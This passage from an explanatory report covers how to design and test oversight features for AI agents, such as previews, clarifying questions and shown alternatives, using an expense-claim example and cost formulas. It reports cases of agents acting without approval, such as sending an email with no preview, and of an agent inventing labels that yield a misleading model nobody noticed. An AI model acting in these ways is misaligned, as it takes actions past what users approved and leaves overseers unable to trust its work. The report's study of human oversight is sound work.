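The ratings are medians. The differences in alternatives considered and mental demand were statistically significant, but the difference in noticing unrequested choices was not (p = .242). That rating is the most relevant to the teacher's problem, so the evidence that Sidecar reveals assumptions comes mainly from interviews. Six participants described discovering an unwanted choice while the agent was still working. One realised during the run that the agent was building the wrong kind of game and stepped in. When working without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was making until the finished interface appeared.

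Sidecar also gave people suggestions, a chat with access to what the agent was doing and somewhere to write down ideas, so the study can't isolate the effect of listing the agent's choices. Any of these other features could have kept people on the page, and the suggestions alone could explain why they considered more alternatives. Pu and colleagues didn't compare the panel with a version that had only the chat or only the list of choices. They also didn't measure whether the videos and web tools were better. Five people said the panel was more engaging because it was new, an effect that may not last.

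Many people paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so staying on the page doesn't necessarily mean they were overseeing the agent. Staying is also not always worth the effort. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking, but they got tired when suggestions came too quickly or were too far ahead of the agent's current work.

The choices worth showing depend on the user. One designer had no interest in which algorithm the agent chose, because she was happy to leave that to the agent, but she wanted to know where it got its spacing and font. An expense clerk would want to know about the exchange rate, but probably not which software library the agent used to read the receipts.

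### Asking first, showing afterwards or inferring the answer

When its instructions don't cover a choice, an agent can ask the user, make an assumption and show it afterwards, or infer the user's preference from their past behaviour.

| | What the clerk sees | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "Should I use the exchange rate on the day of purchase or the day of the claim?" | Prevents the mistake before other work depends on it | The agent has to recognise the choice in advance, and may have to wait for an answer |
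| Show afterwards | "I used the rate on the day of the claim. The purchase-day rate would change 30 amounts." | The agent can finish without stopping, and the clerk sees what the choice affects | The clerk has to read it, and the agent may have to redo work |
| Infer from past behaviour | "I used the purchase-day rate, as you did last month", or nothing at all | Takes the least of the clerk's time | The old preference may not fit the new task |

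The best evidence for asking first comes from programming. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed important context from a set of real software problems. They gave the problems to a standard agent and to a system in which one part looks for missing information and another writes the code. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard agent solved 61.2% of the problems and the two-part system solved 69.4%, close to the result for agents with complete instructions. The two-part system asked fewer questions about simple problems.

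Some of that improvement could come from dividing up the work rather than from the questions. The success rates also leave out the time a person would spend answering. Later work suggests that agents could ask better questions. *CONTRA* (2026) found that the method from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions, and *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports handling more of the ambiguous tasks with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions than other methods.

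Agents that haven't been set up to ask questions rarely ask good ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks with simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question more than 5% of the time. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

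A sensible question can also do harm if the user doesn't know the answer. In one task, an agent succeeded when it didn't ask which year the user meant, but failed every time it asked. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, and the website only had data for 2024.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose a rule for deciding which questions are worth asking. The agent compares the result it expects if it acts now with the result it expects after hearing the answer:

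value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (best expected result given that answer) − (best expected result now).

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts without asking if no question is worth the burden. Suppose the expense agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its exchange rate is wrong, and correcting the foreign claims later would take an hour. Acting without asking would then lead to 12 minutes of corrections on average (20% of 60). If the clerk certainly knows the answer and needs two minutes to give it, asking saves 10 minutes on average. If the agent were instead unsure about the order of the columns, which takes one minute to change, the same 20% chance of being wrong would lead to only 12 seconds of corrections on average, so the agent shouldn't ask.

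The rule works only if the agent detects that it is making a choice. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, all three agents usually answered incomplete questions without indicating that anything was missing. When they did indicate a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. For three of the four kinds of omission, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that didn't. The agents may have detected only the most serious gaps, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. The experiments also didn't let anyone correct the assumptions, and allowing correction is the main reason to show them.

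Users seem willing to answer some questions. In the Magentic-UI study, half of the 12 participants wanted the agent to ask more questions, and two preferred to get them all at once. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that some choices appear only after the agent has started, and that asking about every choice would overburden people. They later found that a list of the agent's assumptions could prompt useful disagreement, as three people said they would have changed some of them for their own purposes.

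An agent that infers a user's preferences can ask fewer questions, but this works best for choices that stay the same. The company's exchange-rate rule probably applies every month, while the pupils on one school trip may live in different places from those on the last. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* is a benchmark for how well coding assistants adapt to a user's ambiguous requests over several sessions. One reader's comment on it warned about assistants applying last month's preferences to this week's problems. An agent that infers a preference should therefore still show what it assumed, so that the user can correct it.

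None of the experiments described here directly compares asking first with showing the assumption afterwards. *Is That Clear?* (2026) compared an assistant that asked questions before helping with everyday decisions with one that answered immediately, but neither showed its assumptions afterwards. The study's planted mistakes also broke conditions that participants had in writing, so participants could find them without thinking of something they had left unsaid.

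*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) comes closer, although the user was simulated. It measured how often agents completed computer tasks when given the original instructions, clearer instructions, or a second attempt after a failure.

| Tasks completed | GPT-5 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6% | 70.2% |
| Clearer instructions from the start | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Second attempt, knowing only that the first had failed | 64.5% | 73.2% |
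| Second attempt, with specific feedback | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Specific feedback after the first attempt worked best for both models, perhaps because some ambiguities became apparent only once the agent had started. But the agents also got a second attempt, and the simulated user knew whether the first had failed and why. The teacher, by contrast, doesn't learn that the tickets are wrong until arriving at the aquarium, when it is too late for the agent to try again.

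A direct comparison would need participants who know something relevant but don't think to mention it. It could also use a method from Kumar and colleagues, who recorded whether people first mentioned each requirement unprompted, in reply to a question, after reading a plan, or after seeing the finished work.

Until someone runs that experiment, an agent should ask about choices it can foresee that would be hard to correct, preferably all at once. The expense agent should ask about the exchange rate before it starts. If it finds halfway through that the policy doesn't say whether the hotel limit includes breakfast, it can make an assumption and carry on. Before any payments go out, it should show the clerk the total under each reading of the policy and list the claims that would change.

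## Weighing the features for a given task

If the expense agent had every feature covered so far, reading about the claims could take the clerk longer than working them out herself. The company therefore has to choose among the features. It can start by estimating how much each one is worth for a single output, here the amount for one claim.

### The net benefit of a feature

A feature benefits the company when it leads the clerk to catch a wrong amount that she would otherwise have approved. It does harm when it leads her to reject a correct amount, and it usually takes time in both cases. Expressed in money,

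net benefit per output = p × ΔC × L − (1 − p) × ΔF × R − K.

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, ΔC is the rise in the catch rate, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. ΔF is the rise in the false alarm rate, R is the cost of rejecting a correct output, and K is the cost of the extra time and computing. A clerk who catches an error still has to correct it, so L should include only the additional loss from missing it.

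Suppose the company is considering showing alternatives for every claim, such as the amount under a different exchange rate or hotel limit. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people several data analyses instead of one, the review took 138 seconds longer. At $60 an hour, that much of the clerk's time costs $2.30. If the agent gets 10% of the amounts wrong and the display raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points, the clerk catches two more errors in every 100 claims, for $230. The display therefore pays for itself only if an uncaught error costs more than $115.

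With a more accurate agent, the clerk spends the same time but finds fewer errors. If only 1% of the amounts are wrong, she has to review 500 claims to catch one more error, so an uncaught error would have to cost more than $1,150 to justify her time.

False alarms raise the threshold too. Suppose the display also raises the false alarm rate by 5 percentage points, and the clerk spends five minutes, worth $5, reworking each correct amount she rejects. With 90 correct amounts in every 100, this adds $22.50 to the $230 and raises the threshold from $115 to about $126.

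| Share of amounts that are wrong | Rise in false alarm rate | An uncaught error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | $1,150 |
| 10% | None | $115 |
| 10% | 5 points, at $5 each | $126 |
| 20% (the clerk's original batch) | None | $57.50 |
| 35% (the amounts marked "65% sure" in an earlier example) | None | $33 |

If the agent's confidence figures are reliable, the company could show alternatives only for the claim amounts with the lowest confidence, where users would find more errors in the same two minutes.

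Even a display that passes this test may not be the best use of the clerk's time. Suppose reworking a claim from scratch costs $5 and catches every error, while she would otherwise catch 40% of them. Reworking 100 claims then finds six more errors for $500, or about $83 each. Showing alternatives costs $115 for each extra error caught, so the company would do better to have her rework some of the claims. The display makes more sense for tasks that take hours to redo, as many data analyses do.

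Only one figure in this example, the 138 seconds, comes from an experiment. Its uncertainty range is 103 to 173 seconds, which puts the $115 threshold anywhere between $86 and $144. Comparing expense amounts may well also be quicker than comparing statistical analyses. The 20-point and 5-point rises are assumptions, because the experiment measured how far people moved towards an extreme result, not how many errors they caught. The $2.30 leaves out the cost of the extra computing, which wasn't measured. The company can estimate p by running the agent on old claims whose correct amounts it knows, and can take L and R from its own records. It has to test the display on its own clerks to learn the two rises.

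In an experiment on permission prompts, Hossain and colleagues replaced a short description with a statement of the action's effect. The catch rate rose by 31 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 6. Each decision also took about 17 seconds longer, which would cost 28 cents at $60 an hour. If 10% of requests are unsafe and each wrongly refused request costs $5, the longer prompt pays for itself when an unsafe action costs more than about $18. The threshold would probably be higher in everyday work, where people are likely to catch fewer unsafe requests than in the experiment.

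High stakes can't justify a feature that makes users catch fewer errors. Exploratory results in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* suggest that people distinguished correct from incorrect predictions best when they saw no explanation, and took longest to respond when the explanation was extremely persuasive. An explanation with both effects would slow users down and make them miss more errors, so it would do more harm as the stakes rose.

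### Stakes and reversibility

The loss L depends on what can still happen after the clerk misses an error. If she misses a wrong amount in a draft that a colleague will check, the company may lose nothing. If she misses it just before the payment goes out, the company has to get the money back. A display that isn't worth using for drafts may therefore be worth using at the final check.

Users also seem to care about when an action becomes irreversible. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each of five tasks, the students rated how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

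| Task | Stakes, as the researchers rated them | Trust (1 to 5) | Wanted the agent to ask first (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

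The assignment check had the highest stakes, yet students wanted the agent to ask first less than in any other task. The agent only identified the file, and the student could still check it before submitting it. The email went to another person, and the student couldn't take it back. The tasks also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the ratings whether students cared more about reversibility or about someone else seeing the result.

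All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, although the task was to have the agent draft and send the email. One student had told the agent to send it and still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Telling an agent to send an email evidently doesn't mean approving its wording, so the agent should show the final text before sending it.

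Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which users accept the quality of the work but wish the agent hadn't acted without asking. Lower quality may explain some of the regret, since the email task also had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks). The ratings are also partly a reaction to this version of OpenClaw, which sends emails without a preview, and all the students did the tasks in the same order. The ratings show what people want, but they don't show whether people would catch an agent's errors. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they could have rejected. A preview gives users the final say over what goes out in their name, but the company shouldn't count on it to stop most errors.

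When users can undo an action, a record of it may be enough. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them. Pochampally and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a running log of the files an agent touches, which would inform users without asking them to approve each step.

### Ease of checking and the user's expertise

A display helps users catch more errors only if they can recognise the errors it shows. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied this with 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, software engineering, product management and design. The participants had 30 minutes to work with a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

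The data didn't record which employees had left, as stated in the instructions. On its own, the agent used some of the variables to make up the missing labels, then predicted those labels from the same variables. For instance, it might label everyone who works long hours as likely to leave, then find that long hours predict leaving. The resulting model is about 90% accurate or better at predicting the made-up labels, but it provides no information about who really leaves.

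Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 produced one with this flaw, and none of those 11 noticed it. They were seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts, so expertise offered limited protection. On questions about their own work, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to several additional agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

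Participants also reviewed a flawed report without AI. More than half of them caught most of the errors that were plain from the text, but almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the evidence for it. For example, nobody noticed that the report explained what a negative correlation would mean when the actual correlations were about −0.005, or practically zero. This is another reason to put a claim and its evidence side by side.

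The study had only 20 people and one task, so its findings are suggestive at best, but they are a reason not to let users choose their own level of oversight. Seven of the 12 novices overestimated how involved they would be, and none underestimated it. People who trusted agents more were also more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were no better.

For people with little expertise, Ma and colleagues suggest smaller steps and a list of what to check. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026) likewise favours short displays of the key choices, in a form people can understand without data-science training. A new clerk could answer "Is the date on this receipt 14 March?" but might not know how to use a copy of the travel policy. An experienced clerk may get more from seeing intermediate results and being able to change them, provided she has time to do so.

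The value of a display also depends on what people would do without it. Of 16 participants in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% said they checked an AI's calculations by hand. A display that speeds up this checking could save them time, which would make K negative. A change in layout alone can save time. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a redesigned record let eight people answer questions about an agent's work in 90 seconds on average instead of 145. At $60 an hour, that saves about 92 cents per question.

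### How much the request leaves open

Showing alternatives takes time without helping anyone find an error if the request and the company's rules settle every choice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend showing alternatives for high-stakes tasks that involve many criteria and depend on the user's circumstances. They consider other approaches better when only one answer is valid, when a mismatch with the user's preferences hardly matters, or when the user wants to work through the task with the agent.

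On open tasks, p has to include results that satisfy the request but don't suit the user. A company that tests its agent only on clear-cut claims will underestimate p. Even specialists can struggle to find the choices an agent has made. All 12 researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) had difficulty reconstructing what their agents had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000.

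A choice that affects many outputs takes much less time per output to review, because the user can review it once for all of them. Suppose the agent has used one exchange rate for 30 foreign claims, with a 20% chance that it is the wrong one, and showing alternatives makes the clerk 20 percentage points more likely to notice the error. If she spends 138 seconds reviewing the rate on each claim, an uncaught error has to cost more than $57.50 per claim to justify the time. If she reviews it once for all 30, the error has to cost more than $1.92 per claim.

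### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts slower work only as a drawback, even if the user learns from it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the people who best understood their own work had finished 30% of the required parts on average, compared with 76% for the rest. One of them said having AI build the whole process would make it hard to go back over the work. A clerk who learns how the agent applies the travel policy may catch errors next month that no display shows. Ma and colleagues measured understanding only right after the task, so the size of this later benefit is unknown.

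The formula also leaves out responsibility. A clear record helps the clerk justify her payments to an auditor even if every amount is right. The students who wanted to read a good email before it went out had a similar interest.

Rare disasters are hard to include in this calculation because nobody knows how rare they are. Suppose the agent could make a mistake that costs $500,000, and a display makes the clerk 20 points more likely to catch it. If the mistake happens once in 10,000 claims, the display is worth $10 per claim. If it happens once in 100,000, the display is worth $1, less than the $2.30 it costs. A company that has processed 5,000 claims without such a mistake can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. The clerk is also likely to stop looking for a mistake they never see. A fixed limit is safer. For example, software can block any payment above $5,000 until a second person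 approves it.

Finally, the benefits of several features don't simply add up, because they compete for the same attention. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that this attention also declines the longer people monitor a system. Suppose receipt images and alternatives each raise the catch rate from 40% to 60% on their own, but only to 65% together. If the payment sheet already has the images, adding alternatives raises the catch rate by 5 points instead of 20, and the $115 threshold rises to $460.

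### Matching features to tasks

These pairings are judgements based on the formula and the experiments on each feature. No experiment has compared all the features on the same task.

| Condition | Feature | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap and easy to undo | Short self-report, with the action trace kept in storage | The user can correct mistakes later | Some mistakes go unnoticed |
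| The action reaches other people or is hard to undo | Preview of the exact action, with a permission prompt | It is the last chance to stop a mistake | Interruptions, and less attention to each prompt as they multiply |
| One foreseeable choice affects many outputs | Question before the work starts | One answer can prevent many errors | The agent may have to wait, and the user may not know the answer |
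| The agent makes choices that nobody foresaw | Alternatives afterwards, with the results they would change | Users rarely think of alternatives themselves | Review time and extra computing |
| A document can settle whether the output is right | The relevant passage or image beside the output | A comparison takes seconds | It shows only what the agent found |
| There are many outputs and few errors | Outputs sorted by confidence, if tests show that it tracks accuracy | The user checks the likeliest errors first | Confident errors get less attention |
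| The user knows little about the subject | Specific checks in plain words | The user can't judge the method as a whole | Somebody has to write the checks, and they miss unexpected errors |
| The user is an expert | Intermediate results that the user can change | Experts can question the method and add what they know | The work takes longer |
| Somebody may investigate the result later | Complete action trace, opened on request | It helps to find the cause of an error | Storage, and the risk of exposing private data |

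A task often meets several of these conditions. The expense agent handles many similar amounts, makes some choices that affect whole groups of claims, and ends with payments that are hard to reverse. It therefore needs to ask about the exchange rate at the start, show evidence beside each amount, and preview the payments before making them. It doesn't need to ask permission every time it opens a receipt.

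### Showing detail on request

Designers can reduce the burden on users by showing a short display by default and letting them open the rest. People seem to like this arrangement. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of summary designs, participants wanted an overview that let them go into detail, and in the same group's later experiment with alternative analyses, five participants asked for a simpler first view.

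Whether it also finds errors efficiently depends on which outputs people open. Suppose the clerk can open the alternatives for any claim, 10 of the 100 amounts are wrong, and viewing the alternatives raises the catch rate by 20 points, as before. She opens them for half the wrong amounts and a tenth of the correct ones.

| | Always shown | Opened on request |
|---|---|---|
| Claims viewed in detail, out of 100 | 100 | 14 |
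| Cost of the clerk's time | $230 | $32 |
| Extra errors caught | 2 | 1 |
| Cost per extra error caught | $115 | $32 |

Showing detail only on request costs much less per error caught, but the clerk catches only half as many errors. Always showing the alternatives is worth the extra time if an uncaught error costs more than about $200. If the clerk opened 14 claims at random, each extra error caught would again cost $115, so the button would save time without making her checking more efficient.

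The default display therefore has to contain whatever would make the clerk suspicious. Several people in the first Magentic-UI study looked further only when something in the result seemed unlikely. A misread date doesn't make $212 look unlikely, so the default display should show the date next to the receipt. The reasoning trace can stay behind a button.

Details should also be easy to open. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out manipulative tactics in a chatbot's messages, and reports that people engaged less when a warning took more effort to open. The final design has one compulsory warning, which appears after the user has had time to read the message, and makes later explanations optional. An expense agent could require the clerk to look at the choices that affect many claims and leave the rest optional.

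The order of the items also matters. *Visible Reasoning* (2026) tested a panel that ranks sources by their influence on an answer, and participants consistently started with the top source. Of the 50 participants, 46 rated the ranking as helpful, while the other four found its scores hard to interpret. The ratings don't show whether anyone caught more errors. To help users catch errors, a panel should probably list the most doubtful items first, which aren't necessarily the most influential.

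Some information is worth keeping even if the clerk never opens it. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who build systems in which several agents work together. They described three audiences with different needs. Developers want detailed logs to find faults, users want a summary and a clear statement of what the system can't do, and people responsible for compliance want a record they can audit. Detailed logs can overwhelm users, and a summary can leave out what an auditor needs. Storing one complete record and giving each audience its own view avoids much of this conflict.

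The "catch-22" in the title is that organisations need transparency before they can rely on a system, but often want proof that the system works before they invest in transparency. Another participant said that developers tend to think about transparency only after something goes wrong. By then, a company that kept no record may be unable to find the cause. Storing a record takes none of the clerk's attention, so the company can start on the first day and decide later who should see which parts. It still has to protect employees' private data in the meantime.

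### Features that replace or weaken one another

If the clerk has already chosen the exchange rate, showing her the amounts under other rates adds little. Evidence beside an amount can replace a written explanation when the check is a simple comparison. Confidence and evidence work better together, because confidence helps the clerk decide which claim to check and evidence lets her check it. A plan and a final preview also complement each other, since the agent can make new mistakes after she approves the plan.

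An agent's own check is a poor replacement for a person's. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one participant asked the agent whether its work met the requirements, and another had agents criticise each other's work. Both participants finished every required part, but neither they nor the agents caught the circular prediction. A separate program that checks for this flaw would be more useful than asking the agent another general question.

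One feature weakens another when it gives the user a reason to skip the other. For example, a user who sees a recommendation beside the alternatives may not consider the alternatives. A researcher interviewed for *Atlas* followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent set out the options with reasons. This may have been sensible if the recommendations were good, but a designer who wants the user's independent judgement should let the user choose before showing the recommendation.

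Even evidence can discourage users from checking an agent's work. In the study of summary designs by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one person accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Several others missed information because they didn't look at every screenshot. For the expense agent, one legible image of the receipt is better than a folder of ten documents that makes the amount look well supported.

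Choosing when to show information can reduce the competition for users' attention. Liang and colleagues found that an agent's reasoning helped people more after a run than during it, when they also had to follow the agent's actions on the screen.

### Disclosures the law requires

A company can't leave out a disclosure that the law requires just because its net benefit is negative. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of a system's risk class, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Tridwip (2026), in *EU introduces world’s first AI law*, summarises its main requirements:

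- Companies must tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system.
- Providers of systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video must add marks that software can detect.
- Organisations must disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.
- Organisations must label AI-generated text for the public if no person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

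Generative systems already on the market had extra time to add the marks, until 2 December 2026, according to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's main industry federation. FEDIL also reports that fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray gives lifts and robot-assisted surgical devices as examples of such products, and notes that the amendments left Article 50 largely unchanged.

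These requirements overlap little with the features a clerk needs to check claims. If the agent emails an employee in the EU about a missing receipt and handles the reply, the company must tell the employee they are dealing with an AI system, which takes one sentence. Article 50 covers disclosing AI and its output but doesn't require showing users an agent's plan, reasoning or actions, so the company can still choose those features by their net benefit. It should check the high-risk duties, and the laws of other countries where it operates, before removing any of them.

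## Testing whether a feature helps

The calculations for the expense agent assumed that showing alternatives would raise the clerk's catch rate by 20 percentage points. The company can replace that assumption with a measurement by testing the feature on its own staff, in six steps:

1. State the benefit sought, and the smallest improvement that would justify the feature.
2. Build a version that lacks the feature but is otherwise the same.
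3. Choose outputs that include correct ones, visible failures and silent defects.
4. Measure the catch rate, false alarm rate, time and confidence.
5. Repeat the test over enough sessions for habits to form.
6. Release the feature and watch how people use it.

### Setting up the comparison

The stated benefit has to be specific enough that the test could contradict it. "The display helps clerks review claims" would fit almost any result. A better statement is "clerks catch 60% of wrong amounts instead of 40%, reject no more than 5% of correct ones, and spend at most 20 extra seconds per claim". The company should write this down before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to report whichever measure improved. For example, the combined design that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested for Magentic-UI seemed to succeed on speed but not on errors caught.

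Both versions should show the same agent's work on the same claims, with the same errors. The feature's content should also come from the software that will produce it after release. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their checklists by hand, which is reasonable for a first study, but a released product would generate them with software, which would add its own mistakes.

A visible failure is an error that comes with a warning, such as a failed check. A silent defect is an error in work that looks finished and passes the available checks, like a misread date on a receipt. Testers can use visible failures to measure whether people respond to a warning, and silent defects to measure whether they find errors without one. They also need correct outputs to measure false alarms.

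The company should analyse correct and wrong outputs separately, because an overall average can hide a difference between them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a kind of help that showed people a model's answers on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5 points, which could be chance.

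### A model case: *Looks Fine to Me*

*Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study of programmers, included all three kinds of output in one experiment. It didn't compare displays, but a company could use the same design to compare them. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom had realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One said that finding the AI had cited a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

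In the main experiment, 36 people who knew some Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They couldn't move on until the code passed a set of automatic checks, and were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality. Each person got two tasks with correct code, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect, in varying orders.

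Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since a failed check stopped them from finishing. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The article doesn't report how often participants wrongly flagged correct code, which a test of a display would need to measure.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to check, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Perceived and effective oversight differed widely.

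| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Used the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
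| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed close to 4. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Seeing their results after the first three tasks hardly changed their average confidence on silent-defect tasks, which went from 4.17 to 4.09.

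People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8), although some of that time presumably went into fixing it. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably predicted who would catch a defect, so a company can leave out these measurements.

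### Running the test that would reveal the defect

People rarely missed silent defects because they hadn't checked at all. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
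| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check.

In the task about members' charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund reveals the defect, because the total should be zero but the code gives $50. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal it. A test with a cancelled charge is sensible, but it would pass because the code handled cancellations correctly. Tests can't show whether the code handles refunds correctly unless at least one of them includes a refund.

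Even the right test helps only if the person understands the result. In five attempts, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

The expense clerk could likewise add up the payment sheet twice, confirm that every claim has a receipt and ask the agent whether it is sure. All three checks would still pass if the agent had used the exchange rate from the wrong day. To find that mistake, she would have to compare the rate it used with the rate for the purchase date. More checking helps only if it can expose the errors that occur, so a company testing a display should record which checks people make.

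Better checks seem to explain much of the improvement during the experiment. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. About 92% of attempts in each half included extra checks, but in the second half more of those checks could reveal the defect, and people interpreted the results better. Practice and the feedback between the halves could both have contributed. The researchers suggest that software could point out untested requirements, but they haven't tried this.

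Programming skill also mattered. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The company should therefore test its display on expense clerks, not on whoever is easiest to recruit. Of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

### Why votes and trust ratings are not enough

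Asking people which display they prefer takes much less work than planting errors. But people who miss an error usually don't know they missed it, so the miss can't lower their rating of the display.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of meals. Participants judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Sixty-five of them saw two kinds of explanation, one listing the ingredients the AI had recognised and the other showing four meals it had classed as similar.

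| | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Trusted it more | 65% | 35% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People would have voted for the list of ingredients, but they did 15 points worse with it when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

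Changing the task also changed people's preferences. When other participants had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, 62% preferred the similar meals. So did 8 of 11 people who did the original task while thinking aloud, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. Thinking aloud can help show why people miss errors, but the company should measure catch rates in separate sessions where clerks work silently.

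Another problem with trust ratings is that a display which raises trust could plausibly reduce checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). These correlations don't show that trust caused either behaviour.

Users' confidence ratings can't replace a catch rate either. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged statements an AI had written about what a piece of code does. They correctly judged 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Explanations of the statements didn't help overall.

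Ratings are still worth collecting, because they help predict which tool people will choose. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) predicted people's choices between AI partners with 81% to 84% accuracy from their ratings, but with only 62% accuracy from objective measures of performance. If two displays have similar catch rates and take similar time, the company should use the one its clerks prefer.

### How many people to test

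Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. One group of clerks uses the old display and another uses the new one, and each clerk judges one planted error. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference they are looking for, which they call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

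n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve for the 5% level and 80% power. This gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 people per group and 190 in total. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives 97 per group.

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes 385 people per group. Detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 5% to 10% would take about 432 judgements of correct amounts per group, even if each came from a different clerk.

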